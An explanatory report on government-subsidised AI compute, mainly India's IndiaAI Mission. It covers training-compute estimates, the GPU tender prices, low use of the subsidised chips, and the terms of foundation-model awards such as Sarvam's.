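# Government-subsidised AI chips and which countries can train frontier models

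## What governments subsidise, and why training takes so many chips

A compute subsidy is public money that lowers the price of computing time for users a government chooses, mostly startups, researchers and public bodies. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most used for AI), and providers price and ration access by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. India's scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion) over five years. By February 2026 it offered more than 38,000 GPUs, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a briefing from the Indian government's press office.

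Some of this money pays for modest projects, but the more ambitious aim is a national model, which is a foundation model that a domestic developer trains with its government's support. A foundation model is a general model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. How close a national model comes to the frontier, the highest general capability available at the time, depends heavily on how much compute its developer can get.

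### Four forms of subsidy

The simplest subsidy is a discount on commercial cloud time. Private companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the user's bill. India mainly uses this approach. MeitY (2025), the country's IT ministry, invited cloud and data-centre companies to offer GPU time to approved users. The state covers 40% of the cost for most work and all of it for developers of foundation models, according to an unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that Chinese cities offer similar subsidies. Beijing covers up to 30% of computing costs from an annual fund of 100 million RMB, and Shenzhen covers up to 50% from a fund of 500 million RMB.

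A grant or voucher instead gives the user money or a coupon to spend with a supplier. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, for example, is a grant that pays two-thirds of a small company's cloud bill if the data centre is in Canada and half if it is abroad, for projects that cost between C$100,000 and C$5 million (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Program Guide*, 2025). The company pays first and claims the fund's share back afterwards, so the grant is less help to a firm that is short of cash.

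Other governments own supercomputers and offer time on them, sometimes for free. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Japan's ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, among these public systems. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (2026) notes that public supercomputers normally charge fees, but support programmes can cut them to little or nothing.

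In the fourth form, the government supplies chips or GPU time and requires something in return, such as shares in the company or publication of the model. Real schemes mix the forms. For instance, some of Canada's grants are repayable, but the government can waive repayment if the company reaches agreed milestones, such as registering significant intellectual property in Canada.

### The stages of training

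Developers build a language model in stages that require very different numbers of GPUs. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text of trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the error. Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

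Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal questions or crop advice. A startup can fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) without pre-training a model of its own. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.

In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete breakdown of the GPU-hours used in training. Their employer, the Italian technology company Engineering Group, trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens, about a quarter of them Italian. Pre-training took roughly 235,000 of some 250,000 GPU-hours, on up to 512 Nvidia A100s over 23 days. Post-training took about 4,000 GPU-hours, on 16 to 64 GPUs.

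Those proportions no longer hold for the most ambitious open-weight models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained its Beam model with reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300s for four weeks. That is about 7 million GPU-hours if every chip ran throughout, and the model was still improving as Reflection added compute. A government that budgets only for pre-training will therefore not cover all the compute such a model needs.

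Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant interviewed in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), estimated that more than 60% of the startups asking for subsidised GPUs want them for inference, a smaller job than training. He also estimated that training consumes around 80% of the GPU-hours. If he is roughly right, a few training runs use most of the chips.

### How much compute a model takes

Two numbers give a good estimate of the arithmetic in a training run:

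$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications), $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

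The calculation counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion of them for any one token, so its pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Counting every parameter would make this figure about twenty times too high.

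The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that grow with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while a more detailed count by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

A second formula turns FLOP into the unit that governments hand out:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{C}{H \times U \times 3{,}600}$$

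$H$ is the peak speed of one GPU in FLOP per second, $U$ is utilisation (the average share of that peak the run achieves) and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

Take a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is about what a model with 17 billion active parameters needs for 10 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. (NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes a technique that sets half the parameters to zero in a fixed pattern.) At 35% utilisation:

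$$\frac{10^{24}}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.35 \times 3{,}600} \approx 800{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A thousand H100s would finish in about 33 days. One H100 would need 91 years.

Utilisation is the soft number here. Language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, and Meta achieved 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, a result that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses for its own estimates. Smaller teams often do worse. Engineering Group averaged about 21% in pre-training. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes Turkish legal models that a team trained on the public supercomputer MareNostrum 5, gives medians of around 20%. The difference is expensive:

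| Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on H100s | Days on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 million | 59 |
| 35% | 0.8 million | 33 |
| 40% | 0.7 million | 29 |

Two developers with the same allocation of GPU-hours can get very different amounts of training out of it. An engineer who raises utilisation from 20% to 40% adds as much usable computing to a project as doubling its chips would.

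The formula also covers only the training run that produces the model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which use the same two estimation methods, let developers exclude exploratory research and some failed experiments from the total. That is reasonable for a legal threshold, but a developer applying for subsidised chips also needs GPU-hours for that work.

### Why the chips have to sit together

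State-of-the-art training runs usually last two to four months, so a developer who wants more FLOP mostly has to run more chips at once. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which worked hard on efficiency, used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model.

Training also needs many chips because of the memory it requires. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, Beam's parameters alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill 13 H100s, and training has to store several more numbers for each parameter.

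These chips must exchange data throughout training. In a common arrangement, each group of GPUs processes a different slice of the training data, calculates corrections to the model's parameters, and combines them with those from every other group before the next step begins. This happens many thousands of times in a run, and each time the whole cluster waits for its slowest link. Within a server, Nvidia's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second to and from an H100, compared with 128 over standard PCIe. Between servers, large clusters use specialised networks such as InfiniBand.

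Even the position of chips within a data centre affects how fast a job runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that assigning a job to machines at random in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower, because traffic clogs the network. Ordinary links between cities are far slower than those inside a data centre.

A country's total number of GPUs is therefore a poor guide to the largest model it can train. Operators can spread inference requests over smaller sites, so ten sites with 1,000 GPUs each can serve many users. But a large training run depends on the biggest connected block of chips that one developer can use for weeks at a time.

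### Why governments pay

Governments most often cite cost as the reason for these subsidies. PIB argues that limited access to computing power has confined AI development to a few large institutions, and Canada's fund is meant to offset what its guide calls the most expensive component of AI innovation. Researchers call the underlying inequality the "compute divide", which Winsta (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of AI*, defines as the growing gap between those who can and cannot afford to develop cutting-edge AI. Winsta sorts countries into a Compute North with abundant infrastructure, a Compute South with moderate access, and Compute Deserts where little frontier development takes place.

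Access to chips is also unequal within rich countries. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

Language is another reason for subsidies. India wants models trained on Indian data and languages because it expects them to serve local needs better, and Engineering Group makes a similar case for Italian. Governments also want security of supply, or "technological self-reliance" in PIB's phrase, because a country that rents all its models and chips from abroad can lose access to them. They want a domestic industry too, so Canada's fund favours companies with a clear path to a commercial product.

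These aims can conflict. A government that cares only about cost should pay for the cheapest GPU-hour, even if it is in a foreign data centre. Canada compromises by paying a lower share of bills for foreign compute, and from April 2027 it will pay none of them. Cheaper compute also does not by itself spread control over AI. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that if a developer trains a model on a public machine and then keeps the parameters private, the public has contributed to the effort without gaining a share of the power.

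Whatever a subsidy's aim, the economic test is whether the work would have happened without it, which economists call additionality. A 40% discount changes the decision only for users who value a GPU-hour at between 60% and 100% of the market price. Users who value it more would have paid full price anyway, so the discount only saves them money, and the rest still won't buy. The number of GPU-hours a scheme subsidises is therefore a poor measure of its effect.

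Canada's rules show how hard the test is to apply. The fund normally covers only costs a company incurs after signing its agreement with the government, which keeps it from paying for work already done. But applicants must already have a contract for compute in place or in progress, and must have either revenue or serious investor interest. Those conditions screen out weak projects, but they also favour companies that were probably going to buy at least some of the compute anyway.

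Subsidised fine-tuning can still cost more than it is worth. Qian and colleagues model one AI provider that sells fine-tuning and inference to two competing firms, with the state paying a share of the provider's fine-tuning costs. In their model, consumers always gain, because the firms fine-tune on more data and their products improve. But the gain can exceed the public spending only if $c_F + 2c_V$ is below a threshold, where $c_F$ is the cost of compute and $c_V$ is the cost of preparing data. Even then, there is an optimal subsidy rate, and above some higher rate the spending exceeds the gain.

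The model leaves out pre-training, national security and any benefits beyond those to the products' consumers, so it cannot show whether a national model is worth paying for. But its point that cheap chips improve a product less where good data is expensive to prepare still applies. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, made the same complaint about Indian languages to Singh: "50,000 H100s will not save you" if the training corpus is thin.

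## How India buys GPU time and sets the price

Private companies own nearly all the GPUs in India's scheme, so the government has to negotiate the hourly price. IndiaAI, the IT ministry unit that manages the Mission, does this by tender, with a separate price for each type of machine. The government has also ordered a computer of its own for a state data centre in Delhi. Its speed is about 1.1 exaFLOPS (1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second), according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a news agency's account of a parliamentary reply. That equals roughly 1,100 H100s at 16-bit precision, or fewer if the figure refers to a less precise number format.

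### The budget

When the Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024, it promised public infrastructure with at least 10,000 GPUs, according to PMIndia, the prime minister's website. The Mission's total budget is about $1.1 billion. Compute gets the largest share, ₹4,563.36 crore (44%), according to a minister's written answer reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (Agrawal, 2024). The national dataset platform gets about 2%.

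These are five-year ceilings, and the government has spent far less. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a note from an Indian policy think tank, reports that the Mission spent ₹19.24 crore in the financial year 2024–25. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, later cut that estimate to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the Mission spends the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore in full, it will have used about 18% of its five-year budget after three years. An August 2026 essay on veda.ng, based on a parliamentary annex, reports that IndiaAI had received only ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026.

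Spending is low partly because the government pays its share only when somebody uses a GPU. The average bid in the first tender was ₹115 per GPU-hour, so a 40% subsidy costs the state ₹46 per hour. The compute allocation would therefore pay for about 990 million GPU-hours, enough to run 38,000 chips around the clock for three years. If the state covered the whole price, as it reportedly does for foundation models, the money would still last about 14 months. So a shortage of approved funds doesn't explain why so many of the chips are idle.

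### The tender

IndiaAI invited cloud and data-centre companies to apply on 16 August 2024. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) reports that 19 companies applied, 13 presented to a technical committee, and 10 passed. IndiaAI opened their price bids on 22 January 2025.

Bidders quoted a separate price for each type of chip, each number of chips in a machine, and each length of lease. The lowest bid in a category is called the L1 price. The lowest bidder becomes an empanelled provider (one approved to supply GPU time under the scheme), and other bidders can join it in that category only if they match the L1 price. Approval lasts 36 months, and the two sides can agree to extend it by 12 months.

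E2E Networks bid lowest for the H100 SXM, the version of Nvidia's chip with the fastest links to neighbouring chips. It asked ₹170 an hour on demand, ₹149 with a one-month lease, ₹139 with six months and ₹130 with twelve. It was thus willing to accept 24% less in return for a customer guaranteed for a year.

The matching rule pushes prices down hard, since the most optimistic bidder sets the price for everyone. Companies with higher costs must accept a thin margin or stay out, and some seem to have stayed out. In February 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the qualified bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs. In March it told the house that they had offered 14,517 at L1 rates, 22% fewer.

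Later rounds brought in more companies and somewhat lower prices. By the end of May 2025 the price of the H100 SXM had fallen to ₹153, where it remained in March 2026, when IndiaAI published a guide to portal prices. The prices of several other chips also fell by exactly 10%, which looks more like an across-the-board revision than the result of separate competitions.

### What a GPU-hour costs the user

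A user applies through the IndiaAI Compute Portal for a type of machine, a number of hours and a subsidy. Once IndiaAI approves the request, the user rents the machine from a provider at the L1 price, and the state pays up to 40% of the cost. For example, renting eight H100 SXMs for a week costs about ₹2.06 lakh (₹206,000), of which the user pays ₹1.23 lakh and the state ₹0.82 lakh. Storage is also cheap, and the lowest bidders offered free data transfer in and out, so a user can move a trained model elsewhere at no charge.

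The next table compares the January 2025 bids with the on-demand prices in IndiaAI's March 2026 guide, *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*. All prices are in rupees per GPU-hour, and the last column shows prices after the 40% subsidy.

| Chip | L1 price, January 2025 | Portal price, March 2026 | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 50 | 45 | 27 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64 | 58 | 35 |
| Nvidia L40S | 75 | 68 | 41 |
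| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 151 | 136 | 82 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140 | 140 | 84 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 170 | 153 | 92 |
| AMD MI300X | 210 | 168 | 101 |
| Nvidia B200 SXM | – | 323 | 194 |

The government usually quotes a single price of ₹65 an hour, which PIB applied to all of the "more than 38,000 high-end GPUs". This price is an average after subsidy. A 40% discount on the average bid of ₹115 gives ₹69, or ₹62 if the average has since fallen by 10%, as the prices of several chips have, so ₹65 is about right as an average. A minister's reply in July 2025, which Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported, gave both the ₹65 average and a price of ₹92 for an H100, which is ₹153 less 40%. Anyone training a large model on H100s therefore pays about 40% more than the advertised rate, unless the state covers the full cost.

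Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives another common figure, ₹140 for an H100 before subsidy. This matches the January 2025 bid for the NVL version of the chip and is within a rupee of the six-month price for the SXM version. Published H100 prices differ mostly because they refer to different versions, lease lengths or stages of the bill, such as before or after subsidy.

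On the portal, a machine with eight 40-gigabyte A100s costs ₹3,175.66 an hour, or ₹397 per GPU, while a machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, which have twice the memory, costs only ₹1,087.20 an hour. Locuz made the lowest original bid for the 40-gigabyte machine, at 11% off the market price. It offered the same discount on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, so it was probably reselling time from a global cloud company at close to list price. An L1 price is the lowest bid in its category, so a category in which no one bids low stays expensive.

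The H200 prices have a similar quirk. One H200 costs ₹140 an hour, but two cost ₹510, four cost ₹1,020 and eight cost ₹1,125. Because each configuration is priced separately, a startup that needs four would pay only 10% more for eight, and might reasonably take them and leave half idle.

A developer who chooses well pays a low price. The training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the previous section, which took 800,000 H100-hours, would cost about ₹12 crore ($1.3 million) at the portal's on-demand price, and about ₹7 crore after the standard subsidy. These figures cover only the final run, not experiments or staff.

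### How the price compares with the market

MeitY published a market price beside every bid in January 2025. E2E bid ₹170 for an H100 SXM, 65% below the market price of ₹480. But these market prices aren't reliable. For a machine with eight of the same chips, E2E again bid ₹170 per GPU, but the market price works out at ₹1,401 per GPU, which makes the discount 88%. For several other machines, including CtrlS's H100 PCIe and Jio's eight-chip MI300X, the market price is exactly one and a half times the bid. The market prices look like list prices that the bidders supplied, and customers may rarely pay them.

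PIB says ₹65 is "nearly one third of the global average cost", which implies a global average of roughly ₹200. PIB doesn't identify the chips or clouds in that average, and it compares a subsidised price with an unsubsidised one. The average bid of ₹115 is a little over 40% below ₹200. If PIB's average is sound, the tender accounts for more of the saving than the subsidy does.

Neither comparison measures the discount available in late 2026. The L1 prices that an official gave Business Standard in October for the MI300X and Gaudi 2 were unchanged from March, but rents elsewhere may have risen or fallen. The official said that L1 prices were still much lower than GPU prices anywhere else, and that providers would have to charge foreign customers more. The official's claim is weak evidence of the gap's size, but the providers' request to sell abroad suggests that a gap exists.

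### Approved, installed, assigned and used

Official statements usually say how many GPUs the Mission has "onboarded". The word covers chips that providers have agreed to supply, whether or not anyone is using them. The counts at other stages are much lower:

| Stage | GPUs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 10,000 | March 2024 |
| Approved in the first two rounds | 34,333 | June 2025 |
| Installed | about 17,300 | June 2025 |
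| Onboarded | 38,231 | March 2026 |
| Committed by providers | 33,099 | early 2026 |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | early 2026 |
| In use | 7,418 | early 2026 |

The two June 2025 figures come from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Providers had six months from February 2025 to install their chips, and Jio Platforms and CtrlS had not yet installed any. The news agency IANS (2026) reported the March 2026 total from a minister's statement to parliament.

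The last three rows are the most revealing but the least official. The Economic Times took them from a letter IndiaAI sent to providers, and veda.ng, which repeats them, advises treating them as press reports until the ministry publishes them. By these figures, users had been assigned 38% of the committed chips and were using 22%. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that users were running only a fifth of the portal's GPUs.

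Some reported totals are higher. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would add 20,000 GPUs within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). In July Outlook Respawn (2026) cited a count of around 62,000 across the Mission's "broader" ecosystem and a target of 100,000 by the end of the year. The 62,000 may include the promised 20,000. But in November the ministry's website still carried a statement, Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, that gave a figure of just over 38,000, and the tender officials described in October was for 10,000.

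GPU-hours offer another way to measure use. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it had supported 237 projects and sanctioned (approved) 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). It gave the same totals in August. The capacity of 38,000 GPUs over a year is

$$38{,}000 \times 24 \times 365 \approx 333 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

and 93.18 lakh is 9.3 million, or about 3% of that. The average project received some 39,000 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of what Engineering Group needed for its 16-billion-parameter model. At the average bid, the whole 9.3 million would cost about ₹107 crore. A 40% subsidy on it would come to ₹43 crore, less than 1% of the compute budget.

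The 3% figure is probably too low for the whole scheme, because the total seems to leave out the foundation-model awards. Sarvam, the startup with the largest award, received 4,096 H100s at a reported cost of ₹246.71 crore. At the six-month price of ₹139, that amount pays for 17.7 million GPU-hours, which is what 4,096 chips provide in 180 days. This one award is therefore almost twice the supposed total. The July reply lists 20 foundation-model proposals separately from the 237 projects, without specifying whether the total includes their hours.

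The number of GPUs in use also suggests that the figure of 9.3 million hours is incomplete, since 7,418 chips running continuously would use that many in 52 days. Adding Sarvam's hours brings the total to about 27 million, or 8% of a year's capacity, and the other foundation-model awards would raise it further. Users may also spread their sanctioned hours over more than a year or never use them. The best available estimate of actual use is still the 22% reported in the press, which is several months old.

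### Why so many chips are idle

Telecomlive says use was low because providers took a long time to install chips, IndiaAI was slow to allocate them, and many users were short of money. Although the headline price is ₹65, a startup that rents 64 H100s for a month at the subsidised on-demand rate still owes about ₹42 lakh (₹4.2 million).

The terms of access put off some users who could pay. Abhijeet Kate, the cloud consultant, told Singh that a seven-day cap on leases creates "real operational risk" for fine-tuning. A developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, but only if they get another lease on suitable machines in time. Engineering Group's 23 days of pre-training would have needed four leases in a row. The cap evidently doesn't apply to everyone, since Sarvam's award reportedly ran for six months and Outlook Respawn describes the cap as a limit on some fine-tuning jobs.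 The cap therefore mainly affects smaller users.

Kate also complained about short contracts and uncertain prices. A startup that has promised its customers a fixed price for a year can't easily absorb a sudden rise in its computing bill, so it may be better off paying slightly more for a GPU with a guaranteed renewal.

Omprakash Subbarao, of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm, told Singh that much of the hardware is better suited to inference than to training frontier models. That may be more accurate for later rounds, but it doesn't fit the first tender very well. According to Business Standard, 12,896 of that tender's 18,693 GPUs were H100s and another 1,480 were H200s. Both are good training chips, and together they made up about 77% of the total. The chips are spread across the data centres of 14 or 15 companies, which limits the size of any one training run. Sarvam's 4,096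 H100s, all from the provider Yotta, are just over a tenth of the official total.

Reliability is the other common complaint. Subbarao pointed to past downtime at AIRAWAT, a government supercomputer for AI, and said the Mission had not fully worked out how to run machines under service guarantees that researchers can plan around. AIRAWAT isn't one of the private clouds on the portal, so its downtime is weak evidence about theirs. But the pricing rule is some cause for concern, because a provider that has to match the lowest bid can't charge extra for better support or spare machines. Unless the contracts penalise downtime, providers make the most money at the L1 price by offering the minimum service.

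### Who pays for the idle hours

Under the original design, providers bore nearly all the risk of idle chips. They bought the hardware, and the state promised to subsidise the hours users rented but did not guarantee any rentals. If a provider sells only 22% of its GPU hours at the average bid, it earns an average of about ₹25 per GPU-hour, counting both rented and idle hours. It may have other customers, but it can't raise the price for portal users to make up the difference. This may be why some providers were slow to install their chips, since waiting for customers first avoids the cost of idle machines.

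By October 2026 the government had accepted that this wasn't working. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. At the industry's request, the government agreed to let providers sell GPU time worldwide at commercial rates so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. This costs the state nothing and uses idle chips, but a provider with a well-paying foreign customer may have little reason to reserve its best machines for Indian startups at ₹153 an hour.

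The other change moves the risk to the state. In the latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and hand it out to startups, researchers and others as they apply. A provider with five years of guaranteed income can borrow more easily and should be willing to bid lower prices. Developers could also benefit, because the state could promise them access for several years, which Subbarao says foundation-model developers need.

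It could be expensive, however. If the government buys every hour on 10,000 GPUs for five years, it will need 438 million GPU-hours. At ₹115 each, the bill would be about ₹5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute allocation. The yearly cost of roughly ₹1,000 crore would equal the whole Mission's budget for 2026–27. Bids might well come in lower, given the 24% discount E2E offered for a one-year lease. A round of cheap chips would also cost much less, about ₹2,500 crore for Gaudi 2s at ₹57 an hour.

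The purchase also would not by itself increase demand. If users used only 22% of the hours, the state would pay about ₹520 for each hour used, more than the ₹480 that MeitY listed as the hourly market price of an H100. The government would be left with ageing chips if better ones came out during the five years. To avoid paying for idle chips, IndiaAI would have to allocate time faster, offer longer leases and probably charge users less than 60% of the price.

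Das and Aryan (2025) reported in *Push for more AI funds* that AI infrastructure providers and technology startups wanted the government to double the Mission's budget to about ₹20,700 crore and support more ambitious projects. A senior official told Das and Aryan that the ministry had received no such proposal and was not considering one.

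## Who gets India's subsidised chips, and on what conditions

India distributes subsidised GPU time in two ways. Startups, researchers and public bodies apply through the compute portal and normally pay at least 60% of the bill. Developers that want to train a foundation model apply through a separate call for proposals, which offers larger awards on terms that IndiaAI agrees with each developer. Far fewer applicants receive these larger awards, but they get most of the money.

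### The portal for ordinary users

IndiaAI sets different eligibility rules for each type of user. A researcher qualifies with an h-index of 5 (at least five papers with five or more citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently well-cited AI journal. A startup needs recognition from the government's industry department, which accepts companies up to ten years old with turnover of up to ₹100 crore. The startup must also have experience in AI and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue (about $53,000) or ₹1 crore in funding. Students can qualify through an IndiaAI fellowship, and government bodies need a letter from a senior official.

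Like Canada's rules, these thresholds favour companies that could probably have paid for some compute anyway. Two founders with a prototype and ₹20 lakh in savings don't qualify, although they might not be able to go ahead with their project without cheap GPU time.

After IndiaAI verifies them, applicants submit a project proposal with a technical approach, the expected impact and an itemised bill. According to the portal's IndiaAI FAQ, IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to run an eight-GPU machine for 26 days, which suits many fine-tuning jobs, but only 2% of what Engineering Group used for its 16-billion-parameter model.

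Larger requests go to a review committee, the PMEC. Applicants must submit them between the 1st and the 25th of the month, and the committee publishes its list of approved users on the 10th of the next month. A startup that misses the 25 March deadline can't apply until 1 April, and gets its answer on 10 May instead of 10 April. Approval lapses unless the user starts within 30 days.

The standard subsidy may also be less than 40% of compute costs. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha that it would pay 40% for eligible users, but two months earlier MeitY had promised "upto 40%". The FAQ gives no scale for smaller subsidies.

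Few people have used this route. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reports just over 300 users in February 2026 and suggests that bureaucratic hurdles were the cause. It also reports 15,114 GPUs in use, about twice the 7,418 given in a letter IndiaAI reportedly sent to providers, so its figure may include chips that IndiaAI had assigned but nobody was using.

By March 2026, 78 of the 190 projects IndiaAI had approved belonged to government entities and 46 to startups and small businesses, according to a minister's reply reported in Lokmat Times (2026). When a ministry or public agency rents GPUs at a 40% discount, the other 60% often comes from public money too, in which case the discount mostly moves the cost from one public budget to another.

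### The call for foundation models

IndiaAI opened its call for foundation models on 30 January 2025 and had received 506 proposals by the end of April, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. It chose the Bengaluru startup Sarvam on 26 April, four days before the third phase of applications closed, and three more startups in May. NeGD (2025), the IT ministry's e-governance division, reported what the three would build: Soket AI an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, Gnani AI a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Gan AI a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model.

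IndiaAI selected eight more developers in September 2025, bringing the total to twelve. PIB calls them all startups, but they include BharatGen, a consortium led by the university IIT Bombay, and a laboratory of the large IT company Tech Mahindra. By July 2026 the government was supporting 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, and developers had publicly released five models, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. If all 20 came from the original 506 proposals, about 4% succeeded.

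Janmabhumi, a Malayalam newspaper, reprinted the English text of the call, which lists seven groups of criteria:

- **Team:** a record in AI research and engineering, including experience of building models.
- **Approach:** the proposed architecture, training method and sources of data, with attention to underrepresented Indian contexts and to cutting time and cost.
- **Timeline:** an "aggressive but realistic" schedule with clear milestones.
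- **Uses:** applications that could address social problems at scale.
- **Ethics:** fairness, work to reduce bias, and compliance with India's data protection and IT laws.
- **Scalability:** performance against industry benchmarks, and a plan for maintaining the model.
- **Finance:** a justified budget and a realistic source of funds.

The call doesn't weight these criteria or set a minimum score, so a panel of IndiaAI experts has wide discretion. A rejected applicant can't tell from the published text whether a better dataset or a more experienced team would have changed the result.

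The panel considered proposals in monthly batches, "first come, first served", and invited the shortlisted developers to present. This let IndiaAI move quickly but favoured companies that had a team and a plan in early 2025. The panel could not compare Sarvam's proposal with any that arrived in the last four days of April, and by then the largest early award was already going to Sarvam.

A university group or an informal team can apply, but it must become a company within 30 days of selection. Outlook Business' *AI Models Seeking Govt Funding Must Address Sector Specific Problems* reports that Abhishek Singh, the senior ministry official who then ran IndiaAI, said a consortium would have to form a single entity belonging to India.

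### What Sarvam received

Sarvam's award is the best documented. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI*, which took its figures from IndiaAI's website, reports 4,096 H100s for six months, a bill of ₹246.71 crore and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore. At the six-month L1 price, the bill covers the whole lease, about 17.7 million GPU-hours. The subsidy is 40% of the bill, the same share an ordinary portal user can get. On these figures, Sarvam had to pay the remaining ₹148.03 crore.

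That doesn't match the 100% subsidy for foundation-model developers that an unnamed source described to Outlook Business. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* repeats the source's remarks and credits them to the news site Moneycontrol, so both reports probably rely on the same source.

Official statements don't agree either. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, which is the whole bill. Two and a half weeks earlier, PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) put state support at up to 25% of startups' compute costs, through a mix of grants and equity. The 25% figure matches neither of the others, and PIB doesn't explain it.

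The 40% and 100% figures could both be right if the state paid the full cost but gave only part of the money as a grant. The equity terms make this plausible.

### The government's shares in Sarvam

In return for the compute, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which cites the Economic Times. These are company debt that must convert into shares at an agreed point, so Sarvam gives up part of its ownership instead of repaying in cash. The newspaper expected the debentures to convert during Sarvam's $300 million funding round, at a valuation of about $1.5 billion, giving the government 1–2% of the company.

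A private deal in the same round offers a way to check that range. The Indian IT company HCLTech agreed to pay ₹1,427.25 crore for 10.46% of Sarvam, as PropNewsTime reported from a regulatory filing, which values the whole company at about ₹13,645 crore. If the government's debentures converted at the same price, its stake would depend on how much of the compute bill they covered:

| Part of the bill that converts | Amount (₹ crore) | Government's stake |
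|---|---|---|
| The 40% recorded as a subsidy | 98.68 | 0.7% |
| The other 60% | 148.03 | 1.1% |
| The whole bill | 246.71 | 1.8% |

The second and third rows fall within the reported 1–2%. The first does only if the debentures convert at least 28% below HCLTech's price. Convertible debt often carries a discount, so the calculation can't rule out the first row, and veda.ng, summarising earlier press reports, describes the ₹98.68 crore subsidy itself as the part that converts.

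Still, the simplest way to reconcile the accounts is that public money covered all of Sarvam's compute, with 40% as a grant and 60% in exchange for future shares. Both the unnamed source's description of 100% support and IndiaAI's record of a 40% subsidy would then be accurate. The net cost to the state would be the same as under the ordinary scheme, provided the shares kept their value. Unlike a portal user, though, Sarvam would have been able to train without first finding ₹148 crore in cash.

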